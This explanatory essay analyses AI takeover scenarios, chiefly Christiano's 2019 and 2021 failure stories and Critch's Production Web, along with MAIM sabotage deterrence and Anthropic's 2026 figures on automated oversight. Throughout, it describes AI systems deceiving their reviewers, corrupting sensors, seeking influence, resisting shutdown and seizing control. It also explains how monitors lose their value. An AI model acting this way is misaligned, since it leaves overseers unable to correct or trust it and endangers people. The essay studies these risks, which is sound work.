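Shulman's argument avoids much of this problem, because only a few governments would have to agree. In 2021 he pointed out that the American economy produced over $20 trillion a year, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together over $40 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

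Shulman then imagined that each government had AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie blatantly about a coming catastrophe. The advisers would warn leaders that unregulated AI was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders. The governments would be few enough to bargain and powerful enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He compared their motive to the motive for avoiding nuclear war, and contrasted it with ideal climate policy, under which governments would make sacrifices for the whole world.

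Honest advisers would correct the payoffs that governments perceive in the game. A government that believed the risk was 10% would not halt, however confident it was that its rival would halt too. If it learned that the risk was 50%, it would need to be only 57% confident. It could reach that confidence more easily if its rival's advisers gave the same warning.

Critch was less confident that leaders would notice in time. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them starts to favour efficient, highly automated business over those values, but the change is too subtle to make leaders meet and regulate it. The group makes its country more productive until that country threatens the other. By then the first country's leaders have too little power to stop the group, and the rival country allows the same change in order to keep up.

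Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humans went extinct. He had lowered this estimate over the previous three years, partly because researchers had become more willing to discuss such outcomes. Advisers who report only sudden dangers would not warn of this gradual loss of control, but the advisers Shulman had in mind would be superintelligent and should notice it.

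Shulman also recognised that AI might let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them, in which case an agreement between a few governments would no longer be enough. He accepted too that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably would not.

Shulman's argument depends most on an honest watchdog, which nobody in Christiano's society knows how to build. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect a different outcome only if people can build one.

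Governments might also get a convincing warning without an honest superintelligence. An AI system could cause a serious accident that people understood, or experts could demonstrate dangerous behaviour in a test that both countries could repeat. This evidence would have to come before the systems became good at hiding their failures.

### Threats of sabotage and the talks of 2026

The two-state game leaves out the option of attacking the other country's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on such attacks, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert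 cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical strikes on data centres.

In the game, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for continuing alone. If the threat cuts that payoff from 14 to 9, a joint halt becomes stable even when neither government worries about losing control of its own AI systems. The threat therefore works even on leaders who do not believe the warnings about AI.

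But MAIM deters a state from getting far ahead, and two states that advance at the same speed may never trigger it, so it could stabilise the race Christiano describes instead of ending it. MAIM also works best against a few large data centres. In the story, military strength comes from an entire automated economy, and trying to sabotage all of it would start a war. A government would also have to know how far its rival had advanced, which is harder when it barely understands its own systems.

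In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi thought that preparing cyberattacks on data centres was the only step connected with the strategy that was not obviously beneficial. Another step was to change the software built into AI chips so that they report their location. He thought the United States could presumably do this but had not done so. Location reports would also help a treaty because inspectors could look for large groups of chips that a government had not declared, although the reports would not show what the chips were computing.

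American policy in 2026 shares some priorities with the defence officials in the story. In late September, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Leading AI companies had by then paused some of their work and asked for rules that would slow all of them down. His refusal is good evidence that the United States would not halt alone, but weaker evidence about a joint halt, since China had not publicly offered one.

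The two governments have at least started to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

Regular talks could give each side a better idea of what the other fears, which would matter a great deal in an assurance game. A government might learn that its rival also wanted only to avoid falling behind. The incident channel could help too, if it let each country learn from the other's accidents. But neither arrangement commits anyone to stop or lets inspectors into a data centre, and a government can report only the incidents it notices.

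## When correction stops being possible

An agreement between governments to halt would help only while people could still carry it out. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people lose that ability one part at a time, and the parts are easy to confuse with one another.

| What people lose | Where it happens in the story | What might restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The will to stop | They could still scrap the new factories, but a country that did so alone would give up its military position | A deal with the rival country, or proof of the danger |
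| The ability to tell whether they should stop | Watchdogs' warnings lead to real changes for a time, then true and bogus warnings start to look alike | An honest watchdog, or a danger that people can see for themselves |
| The ability to design better checks | Work on monitoring becomes "incomprehensibly sophisticated" and passes out of human hands | New ideas for sensors that people can understand |
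| The power to stop | Machines seize data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene | Nothing |

### The order of the losses

In Christiano's story, people first lose the will to stop. Midway through, they decline to shut down the factories, though they still understand the machines well enough to do it. The machines use force only at the very end. The order of events in between is less clear. Christiano mentions that humans have lost control of monitoring before he mentions the watchdogs, but he describes the watchdogs in retrospect, so they may already have failed when humans lost that control.

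People probably lose the ability to tell real warnings from fake ones and the ability to improve their sensors together. Investigating which warnings are real is one way they get ideas for new checks, so they have fewer ideas when they can no longer tell. Meanwhile, the old checks become less adequate for the new machines, which makes the next warning harder to confirm.

A treaty or a frightening accident could change the minds of people who are unwilling to stop deploying AI within a week, as long as they can still recognize a real danger. Once they can't, no warning will convince them that stopping is worth what they would give up. The loss of that judgment is arguably the most serious change in the story, although no machine has attacked anyone yet and nobody could say when people lost it.

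People may also lose the power to stop long before they know it, because they can find out only by trying, and trying gets riskier as the story goes on. In the middle of the story, a country that halts gives up military strength. Later, AI systems maintain the records that deter robbery and kidnapping by drones. A country that switched those systems off while other people's drones kept flying would immediately endanger its citizens.

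Christiano told a reader that if people lost control, the machines would most likely either kill them incidentally while seizing the sensors or set aside a negligible share of their resources to keep people alive and happy. Even if people survived, they would be unable to correct anything.

### How the watchdogs stop being useful

While the watchdogs still work well, they can explain why a particular development is "part of a brewing storm", and people act on it. By the end, they can frighten people about anything, and people have become numb to their warnings.

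Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what has gone wrong. Imagine 1,000 suspect sites, of which 2%, or 20, are dangerous. A good watchdog flags 90% of the dangerous sites and 5% of the harmless ones. That makes 18 correct flags and 49 false alarms, so the chance that a flagged site is dangerous is 18 in 67, or about 27%. If *p* is the share of sites that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous sites that the watchdog flags and *f* the share of harmless sites that it flags, then

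chance that a flagged site is dangerous = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A 27% chance easily justifies a search. It is also useful to know when the watchdog does not flag a site, since only 2 of the 933 unflagged sites are dangerous.

Now let the false alarms increase while the watchdog goes on catching 90% of the dangers:

| Harmless sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is dangerous | Searches for each real danger found |
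|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 4 |
| 20% | 8% | 12 |
| 50% | 4% | 28 |
| 90% | 2% | 50 |

In the last row, the watchdog flags harmless sites as often as dangerous ones, so people would do just as well searching at random. The same is true of a watchdog that flags 99% of both. It misses almost nothing, but the estimate for a flagged site stays at 2%, where it started. An auditor that clears every site is equally uninformative, because the estimate for a cleared site also stays at 2%.

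The people in the story have both kinds of auditor, but consulting both does not help because neither kind's answer depends on what is in the factory.

The example also optimistically assumes that people know how often the watchdog is wrong. To learn that, someone has to search the flagged sites and establish which were harmless, but investigators in the story take a factory apart and still can't tell what the parts are for. They could notice if a watchdog flagged nearly everything, but they couldn't tell the good watchdog from one that flagged 67 sites at random.

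By the end, the alarms carry no information, so people are right to ignore them but not the danger, since 20 of the 1,000 sites are still dangerous. A pessimist who thought 20% of the sites were dangerous still thinks so, an optimist who thought it was one in a thousand still thinks that, and these watchdogs can't settle the argument. A good watchdog would have helped, since its flag would raise the pessimist's estimate for that site from 20% to 82% and the optimist's from 0.1% to nearly 2%.

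### No single moment to prevent

The experts who are unsurprised by the catastrophe do not think they missed anything. There was never "a sudden event that we could have avoided if only we'd known", and another warning would not have helped because they had no method for building better sensors.

The "point of no return" in the story is ambiguous. It could mean the last moment when people could physically stop the machines, which comes very late, or the last moment when they realistically would have, which comes much earlier and has no clear date.

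It may be better to think of the chance of recovery as shrinking over time. The figures below are invented and assume that correcting course gets harder with each year that people haven't done it.

| Year | Chance of correcting course that year | Chance of doing so that year or later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 52% |
| 2 | 20% | 32% |
| 3 | 10% | 15% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The last chance to correct course disappears at the end of year 4. With these numbers, however, wasting the fourth year reduces the chance of correction by only five percentage points, while wasting the first reduces it by 20. Inaction therefore does the most harm at the beginning, when everything still makes sense and nobody is looking for a point of no return.

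A society could try to avoid having to recognize the critical moment by choosing its stopping point in advance. It might agree to halt if investigators could no longer confirm or refute, say, half of the watchdogs' warnings. But people would still have to honour the agreement in the middle of a boom, and nothing in the story suggests that would be easy.

### Why delegation is hard to reverse

In a December 2021 AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Christiano why misaligned AI would be so much worse than a bad employee today. Christiano did not mind the comparison, but he thought the numbers mattered. In a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability, he said, everyone would have ten bad employees, and by default some of them would be running the armies.

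Anyone who wanted to take work back from AI systems would first have to find someone else to do it. If no alternative were nearly as efficient, people might worry about AI in general and still have no good way to opt out, and Christiano thought coordinating to do so could be very hard. They might also be unsure whether things were going well. By the time they learned that things were going badly, the systems might already have taken "the machinery by which you could have chosen to delegate to someone else".

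Filan also wondered why people would keep applying a fix that predictably left room for disaster, which he called "transparently silly". Christiano was not sure it was silly. He described an AI system that cares only about its performance reviews. Each time the owner discovers a deception and starts to judge results over a longer period, the fix works, as it does with the story's Ponzi scheme.

After several years of this, the owner has an AI system with a spotless record and no obvious way to cause harm that would stay hidden throughout the review period. The remaining danger is always of a kind nobody has seen before, involving a longer timescale or a more elaborate plan than any previous failure. Eventually people can check one system only by asking other systems that are also trying to get good reviews. All of them would then do best by deceiving people irreversibly, so that people never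 find out or find out only after losing control of the reviews. Christiano thought it would be hard to tell in any given year whether this was about to happen.

Christiano was more worried about a problem with no known solution than about people neglecting an easy solution. Campaigners can at least ask for a specific remedy when one exists. Without one, they can only say that people should be scared and perhaps stop, and he expected the reply to be that someone else would carry on and do it worse.

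In the interview, Christiano also said that by default he expected people not to put up much of a fight. They would be like a very rich man who gives his subordinates instructions, finds that nothing happens, and can never discover whom to hold responsible. People might therefore lose the ability to stop the machines without ever having tried to. He thought violence was more likely if people became really unhappy and tried to turn the machines off.

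### Whether AI could finish the alignment research first

The most promising way out is for AI systems to do the research that people cannot. In the interview, Christiano expected AI to do most of the alignment work overall, and almost all of it shortly before the end.

A reader of the story asked why its safety researchers don't try methods such as debate, in which AI systems criticize one another's answers to help a human judge. Christiano replied that they do, and that the systems in the story were the product of such methods or of better ones people had thought of by then. He was not sure that any of them changed the outcome. If AI systems failed to solve the problem even with the extra time he expected them to have in reality, he thought it unlikely that people could have solved it in advance.

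Another reader asked whether enhancing human intelligence might let people keep up for longer. Christiano thought it would delay the catastrophe and speed up the search for a solution, but that the delay would be less valuable than it seemed. Suppose it is 2035, with failure expected in 2040 and the singularity in 2045. Nobody could then delay failure by much calendar time. The delay would let researchers use more advanced tools produced by the fast economy, but would give the slow human world little extra time to catch up.

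If today's AI systems are reasonably well aligned, they could supervise the training of slightly more capable ones, which could supervise the next, so that people never have to make one enormous leap. This is a sensible plan, but small errors add up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its good behaviour intact, ten generations in a row succeed only about 60% of the time. Researchers will do much better than that if they can find and repair a bad generation, so the plan relies on people still being able to tell good results from bad.

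Some alignment research is easy to check even when it is hard to produce. For example, researchers can test a method for catching lies on models they have trained to lie. So if people start early, there is a fair chance that AI could finish useful alignment work before they lose the ability to judge it.

### Whether early failures would provoke a strong response

In the interview, Christiano was not persuaded that all misaligned systems would hide their aims until they could take over. Some might do something more mundane, such as cheating on a review or stealing enough to buy an island in the Caribbean, and researchers could learn from those incidents.

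How much early failures help depends on how well people can repair them. If repairs worked at every level of capability, there would be no catastrophe, and if they never worked, accidents would pile up until people demanded a halt. The worst case is when early repairs work well enough that people trust the systems with more responsibility, and then repairs stop working. This happens in Christiano's story, where the Ponzi scheme and the faked factory report frighten people and the fixes reassure them.

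How easily people act on a danger also depends on the kind of harm it does. A nuclear explosion has an obvious cause, and people who see one don't want another. Burning coal brings immediate benefits, while the damage comes decades later and falls mostly on other people. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, but the problem is still unsolved. The early failures in the story are easier to act on than climate change because they quickly hurt identifiable people, but the larger danger is much more like burning coal, with immediate benefits and delayed harm.

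OpenAI's return to training after its pauses in 2026 may be an early example of the middle case. It fits Christiano's worry in the interview that people might explain away a failure by saying they had fixed it.

A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn from such failures. In the interview, Christiano's best guess was that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human workers obsolete. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for expecting very fast progress, might say there was a good chance it would take only a month. People could run several rounds of experiments and perhaps negotiate a treaty in five years, but they could hardly investigate one accident in a month.

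More time should help a great deal on balance, because courts, laboratories and legislatures work at human speed and cannot keep up with a fast takeoff. But people would also grow more dependent on the machines and more used to them in that time.

### How much of their own research AI companies have delegated

AI developers are among the first organisations to hand important work to AI systems, so some of these losses might show up there early. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its own research AI does, how well people oversee that work, and how the company divides its computing power.

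The first measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

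The rise is striking, but the figure is uncertain. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. The figure also doesn't show who makes the decisions, since Claude could lead most of the routine experiments while people chose every important direction.

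People at OpenAI and Anthropic still have the power to stop. Anthropic found that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area of its research that it measured, and no AI system is known to have interfered when the two companies halted or postponed training in 2026. Anthropic expects the risk to grow, and its *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might make humans more likely to lose control. The will to stop is weaker, since Anthropic no longer promises to pause in a close race with less careful rivals.

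Oversight already depends heavily on automation. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which around 50 reached a human. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every thousand, which would mean a person sees roughly one in every one to two million.

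Those 50 cases are valuable because people can still investigate them and learn which alarms were real. People can learn much less from them about what the monitors miss, and as with OpenAI's Astra, a low count of blocked actions does not prove good behaviour. Human attention is also running short elsewhere in the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code.

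Outsiders are in a worse position to tell whether anyone should stop. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme "intelligence explosion" in advance. It also says the evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

METR, which got a closer look than most, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company made as much progress on benchmarks over the past year as in the previous two years. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and guessed that much of the acceleration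 came from AI itself.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Even the people who saw that evidence were unsure, since much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster.

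In the story, people cannot judge the danger because the machines are too complicated. In this case, the obstacle is partly commercial secrecy, which a law or a decision by the company could remove. McCandlish's argument has some merit, but it means competition already limits what the public can know about the pace of AI.

METR's main caveat, which may matter more than its estimate, is that the doubling might hold only for tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, not for messier work that is hard to define. Alignment research includes a lot of messy work, such as deciding what would count as success. If AI speeds up gradable research first, systems could become much more capable before they can help much with aligning their successors.

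Companies also choose how much of this help to use. In one week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety. Within the research that AI was driving, the safety share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs human expertise more than computing power. Still, if AI eventually does most alignment research, as Christiano expected, the 12% is the more important figure to track.

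## What changed from the 2019 account

Christiano described a loss of control with no clear turning point in *What failure looks like* (March 2019), two years before he posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He doubted the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. In Part I of the 2019 post, AI systems become so good at pursuing easily measured goals that these goals crowd out what people want. In Part II, training produces some systems that seek influence, behave well as long as that serves their interests, and then defect together. He thought these were the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment.

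### Part I: goals that are easy to measure

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever would win his vote. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no one can quickly measure whether her victory would lead to the kind of society he wants. Anyone helping him would have to understand the question as well as learn from trial and error.

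Christiano gives several similar pairs. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Institutions already favour the easier goals, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. For a while the measures are useful, but eventually systems find other ways to score well:

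| Institution | What it delivers at first | How it eventually scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Value to consumers, measured by profit | Manipulation, theft, extortion and captured regulators |
| Investment advisers | Growing profits that investors can use to affect the world | Convincing investors that they have had an effect |
| Law enforcement | Fewer complaints and a greater sense of security | Hiding its failures and suppressing complaints |
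| Legislation | Apparent solutions to constituents' problems | Weakening people's ability to notice problems |

People first respond by improving the measures and banning particular abuses. When society becomes too complicated for this, they hand the repairs to systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue measurable goals. Millions of systems with simple goals then resist large reforms. For instance, a police system scored on complaints would work against a reform that made complaining easier.

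Many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong, but their campaigns for reform are poorly directed. Educated people disagree about whether the AI systems' long-term purposes are really worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, and both sides have good arguments. In this outcome, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", human values end up as one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

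### Part II: systems that seek influence

Training searches through a huge number of possible ways of thinking and keeps the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation will also score well, because scoring well gets it influence. Developers therefore cannot use the score to tell it apart from a system that simply does what they want.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They might be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence and few match what people intended. But training changes systems gradually, and a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano found this only partly reassuring. If the system became that sophisticated while its understanding of the intended goal was still imperfect,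 training could improve its score just as easily by making it seek more influence as by improving that understanding. He found it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compares the defences against such systems to an immune system. These defences work only while the defender understands more than the influence-seeker. Once AI can outthink people, the defences have to rely on AI, and those systems may seek influence too.

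At first the influence-seekers earn money for their owners and give sensible advice, though occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take the money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might seize resources and resist being shut down. The much larger danger comes when society depends so heavily on machines that it could not recover if many of them failed together. People would probably stop a system that misbehaved before that point, but afterwards a system has more to gain from its position after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

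Christiano expected the breakdown, which he called "going out with a bang", to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to the shock and make conditions stranger for the rest, so more of them fail, and frightened people add to the damage. This can look much like an ordinary disaster, except that afterwards people would share the world with capable influence-seekers that they probably could not get rid of. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines.

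### The three failures side by side

| | 2019, Part I | 2019, Part II | 2021 story |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the systems pursue | Easily measured goals | Influence | Outcomes that look good to evaluators, even in hindsight |
| How visible the harm is | Ambiguous, though many people feel uneasy | Occasional serious failures, then obvious destruction | Small early failures, then very little until the end |
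| How well institutions perform | They decay into manipulation and false reassurance | They cannot keep influence-seekers out | Very well for a long time |
| What regulation does | Companies capture regulators, and laws only seem to solve problems | Influence-seekers offer reasonable policy advice so that people consult them more | New rules keep people safe while the records remain honest |
| Where competition enters | States that slow down fall behind | Prevention may be too expensive without a clear warning | Rivalry with China rules out stopping alone, and competitiveness affects the choice of rules |
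| How it ends | People gradually lose any real say | Many systems fail together, or leaders find that they no longer have control | Machines corrupt the sensors, and people are dead or powerless |

The systems in the 2021 story most resemble those in Part I of the 2019 account, but they have a better goal. A police system in Part I can score well by hiding crime reports. In the 2021 story, it would also have to satisfy investigators who might find those reports a year later. Researchers dispute whether real systems would keep pursuing such a goal in new situations, and Part II of the 2019 account describes one way they might not.

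Christiano thinks the two dangers are connected. When a reader asked how the failures in the 2021 story could contribute to treachery by AI systems, he replied that people would be using many systems to predict and prevent treachery. If people stayed well enough informed to survive the 2021 failure, he said, they would also have roughly what they needed to avoid treachery, although a cascade of failures across civilization might still defeat them.

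AI systems manipulate consumers, investors and citizens in Part I of the 2019 account, but in the 2021 story they protect people from AI propaganda. When a reader asked why rival factions don't use such propaganda to drive everyone mad, Christiano answered that the systems are still aligned enough to prevent this, and that by the time AI propaganda is that dangerous, most people never see any. He argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead, an equally capable defender can also predict its effect. He thought the problem might still be too hard for the real world to handle.

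People get richer in both accounts, at least for a while. But the institutions in Part I of the 2019 account increasingly produce only the appearance of success, while most of the benefits in the 2021 account seem real until late in the story. People are better educated, healthier and happier "in every way they can measure", and regulators' drone rules prevent robbery and kidnapping.

The 2021 ending combines the goals of Part I with a sudden loss of control like the one in Part II. The loss of control needs no war or natural disaster to trigger it, and no system has to seek influence for its own sake. The systems seize the cameras because that is the surest way to make every report look good. Christiano had already allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that there is no clean line between a measure that breaks down completely and a system that is not even pursuing it.

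### Competition was already there in 2019

The 2019 account already included competition as well as the problem of measurement. In Part I, some states slow down, and they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Christiano adds that appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals the systems pursue, so a country that slowed down would look even worse beside rivals whose systems were working to make them look rich.

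The 2021 story is more specific about the rivals, which are the United States and China, and about what they decide. People consider a shutdown while they could still carry one out, but forecasts show them the cost in advance, so nobody tries to slow down. In the 2019 account, some states do slow down and suffer for it. Competition is harder to observe in the 2021 story because no country has visibly fallen behind after stopping.

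Competition also affects regulation differently. In Part I of the 2019 account, companies weaken the rules by capturing the people who write them. In the 2021 story, this happens only in some domains, and the drone rules stay strong. Competition still influences which rules people choose, even when every official is honest.

In 2019, Christiano used competition differently, to explain where influence-seekers come from. He compared machine learning to competitive economies and natural ecosystems, which can also produce patterns that expand their own influence, such as companies obsessed with growth. An automated company could also come to seek influence if engineers kept adjusting it to perform better, even if no single AI model in it did. This idea is less necessary in the 2021 story because its systems already get their goals from ordinary training on results.

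### Why a competent society gets less warning

In Part II, people broadly understand that their systems might fail together, but they cannot say how large the risk is, and reducing it may be expensive. They may not act until they have had a clear warning. But Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

Suppose AI systems cause 100 small failures a year, and one in 20 would grow into a medium-sized disaster if nobody stepped in. People would then see about five such disasters a year. If people catch 95% of the small failures in time, they see one disaster every four years on average, and there is a 47% chance of seeing none during a three-year takeoff. But if the final catastrophe comes from all the systems failing at once, fixing them one at a time may not make it less likely.

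The repairs in the 2021 story go further by training the systems to avoid any failure that people can detect, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. In a very careful society, people would expect a clean record both from aligned systems and from misaligned ones that hide their failures well. The absence of a scandal would be more reassuring in a careless society, where misaligned systems would probably have caused one by now.

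Successful repairs also lead people to trust the systems with more work. In Part I, people who notice their police suppressing complaints at least have a reason to distrust the system. People in the 2021 story have fewer grievances, and Christiano writes that if they could have predicted being unhappy, they would have taken a different route.

People may still have reason to fix small failures. A series of disasters might provoke a halt, but it might also destroy the trust and institutions needed to organize one.

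### What stayed the same

In both accounts, AI spreads widely through the economy before people lose control. Developers select systems by their results because nobody can reliably build systems with the right goals. Human reasoning falls behind, so people need machines to check other machines, and the checkers have the same flaws. Many people see the general danger but cannot name a date when it became irreversible.

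Both accounts also assume that takeoff is slow enough for AI to be deployed broadly. In 2019 Christiano thought a faster takeoff would make the problems worse and broad deployment less likely. The basic problems would be much the same, but they would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

### How Clarke and Martin classify the scenarios

In September 2021, the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven AI takeover scenarios by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what the systems pursue. All three of Christiano's failures involve gradual progress and many systems. Clarke and Martin class Part I and the 2021 story as outer alignment failures and Part II as an inner alignment failure.

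To separate the two outer failures, they imagine each system seeing the world through a window of human feedback and statistics, and trying to make the view look good. They think the window in Part I is so large and well defined that machines would struggle to kill everyone without it showing through the window, and they put the chance that some people are left alone at perhaps 50%. They think the window in the 2021 story is smaller and its view easier to fake. Less capable machines could then take control, so the point of no return would come sooner, and there would be more accidents on the way.

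This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's descriptions. The measures in Part I include reported crimes and paper wealth, which are narrow and easy to fake, while the society in the 2021 story has satellites, repeated audits and a hundred cameras watching each link. If anything, the 2021 window looks larger. In Clarke and Martin's favour, Christiano had given them feedback, and they invited corrections and reported receiving none.

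Their two discussions of competition also seem to conflict. In the first comparison, they argued that the 2021 story needs somewhat stronger competition than Part I, or faster progress, to explain why people carry on after more accidents. In a follow-up later that month, Martin, with Clarke's help, argued that the story assumes weaker competition, because people cooperate so much on repairs. Both can be right if they concern different pressures, since people in the story resist the pressure to neglect repairs but give in to the pressure to keep deploying.

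The follow-up also compares the abilities the machines need to take over. In Part I they need almost no special ability because people keep handing them power. In the 2021 story they need to be good at hacking, and possibly to control drones or other advanced weapons. The influence-seekers of Part II need less ability than that, since they strike when society is already in trouble and do not have to keep anything looking good.

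### What researchers thought in 2020

Clarke had also helped survey other researchers about which scenarios they considered likely. In August 2020, he, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They published the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

The survey asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of several scenarios. It described Part I as "AIs pursuing easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about", causing people to permanently lose "some influence over the future". Part II involved several AI systems "accidentally being trained to seek influence" and then failing catastrophically, leaving humans extinct or without any influence. The other options were a single hostile system that quickly dominates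 the world, a war that AI enabled or worsened, deliberate misuse of AI, and "other scenarios".

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Despite the similar medians for the named scenarios, individual answers varied widely. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

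The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three misaligned AI scenarios (the single hostile system and the two parts of the 2019 account). The three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%, but medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up to the median of the total.

All of these figures assume that a catastrophe has happened. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports from the full, unpublished paper that respondents gave a median of about 10% for an AI catastrophe, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who put the overall risk at 10% and gave Part I a 12% share of it would give Part I a 1.2% chance of happening. The respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, so they were probably more worried than most AI researchers.

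The questions had other weaknesses. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if people could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently. One commenter on the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* noticed that this could include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. One of the researchers agreed that the instructions should have been clearer and advised readers to treat the results with caution. The scenarios also overlapped, and Carlier and colleagues had asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

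Nobody in the survey gave a probability for the 2021 story, which Christiano had not yet published. The story does not fit neatly under either part of the 2019 account. Its systems pursue goals like those in Part I, but people lose far more than "some" influence. The ending is as bad as in Part II, although training has not accidentally produced systems that seek influence. A respondent who had imagined something similar might have put it under "other scenarios". Some respondents described the scenarios they meant by that option, most of which had never appeared in print.

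## Whether competition or misalignment causes the disaster

Andrew Critch's Production Web and *Another (outer) alignment failure story* appeared within weeks of each other in 2021. The two stories have a lot in common, but Critch and Christiano disagreed about why such stories end badly. Critch emphasised the pressure to keep up with competitors, while Christiano emphasised that the machines are not trying to do what people want. They argued about this at length in the comments, and both hoped the exchange would help junior researchers decide what to work on.

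### The Production Web

The Production Web begins when technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so more and more companies automate. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who get generous retirement packages. The companies switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors little evidence to examine. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to argue in court that the companies are harming anyone, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer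 survive.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch retells this story with different agents taking the steps, and every version ends the same way. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

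Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because interfering with one participant doesn't change the result, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who takes which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

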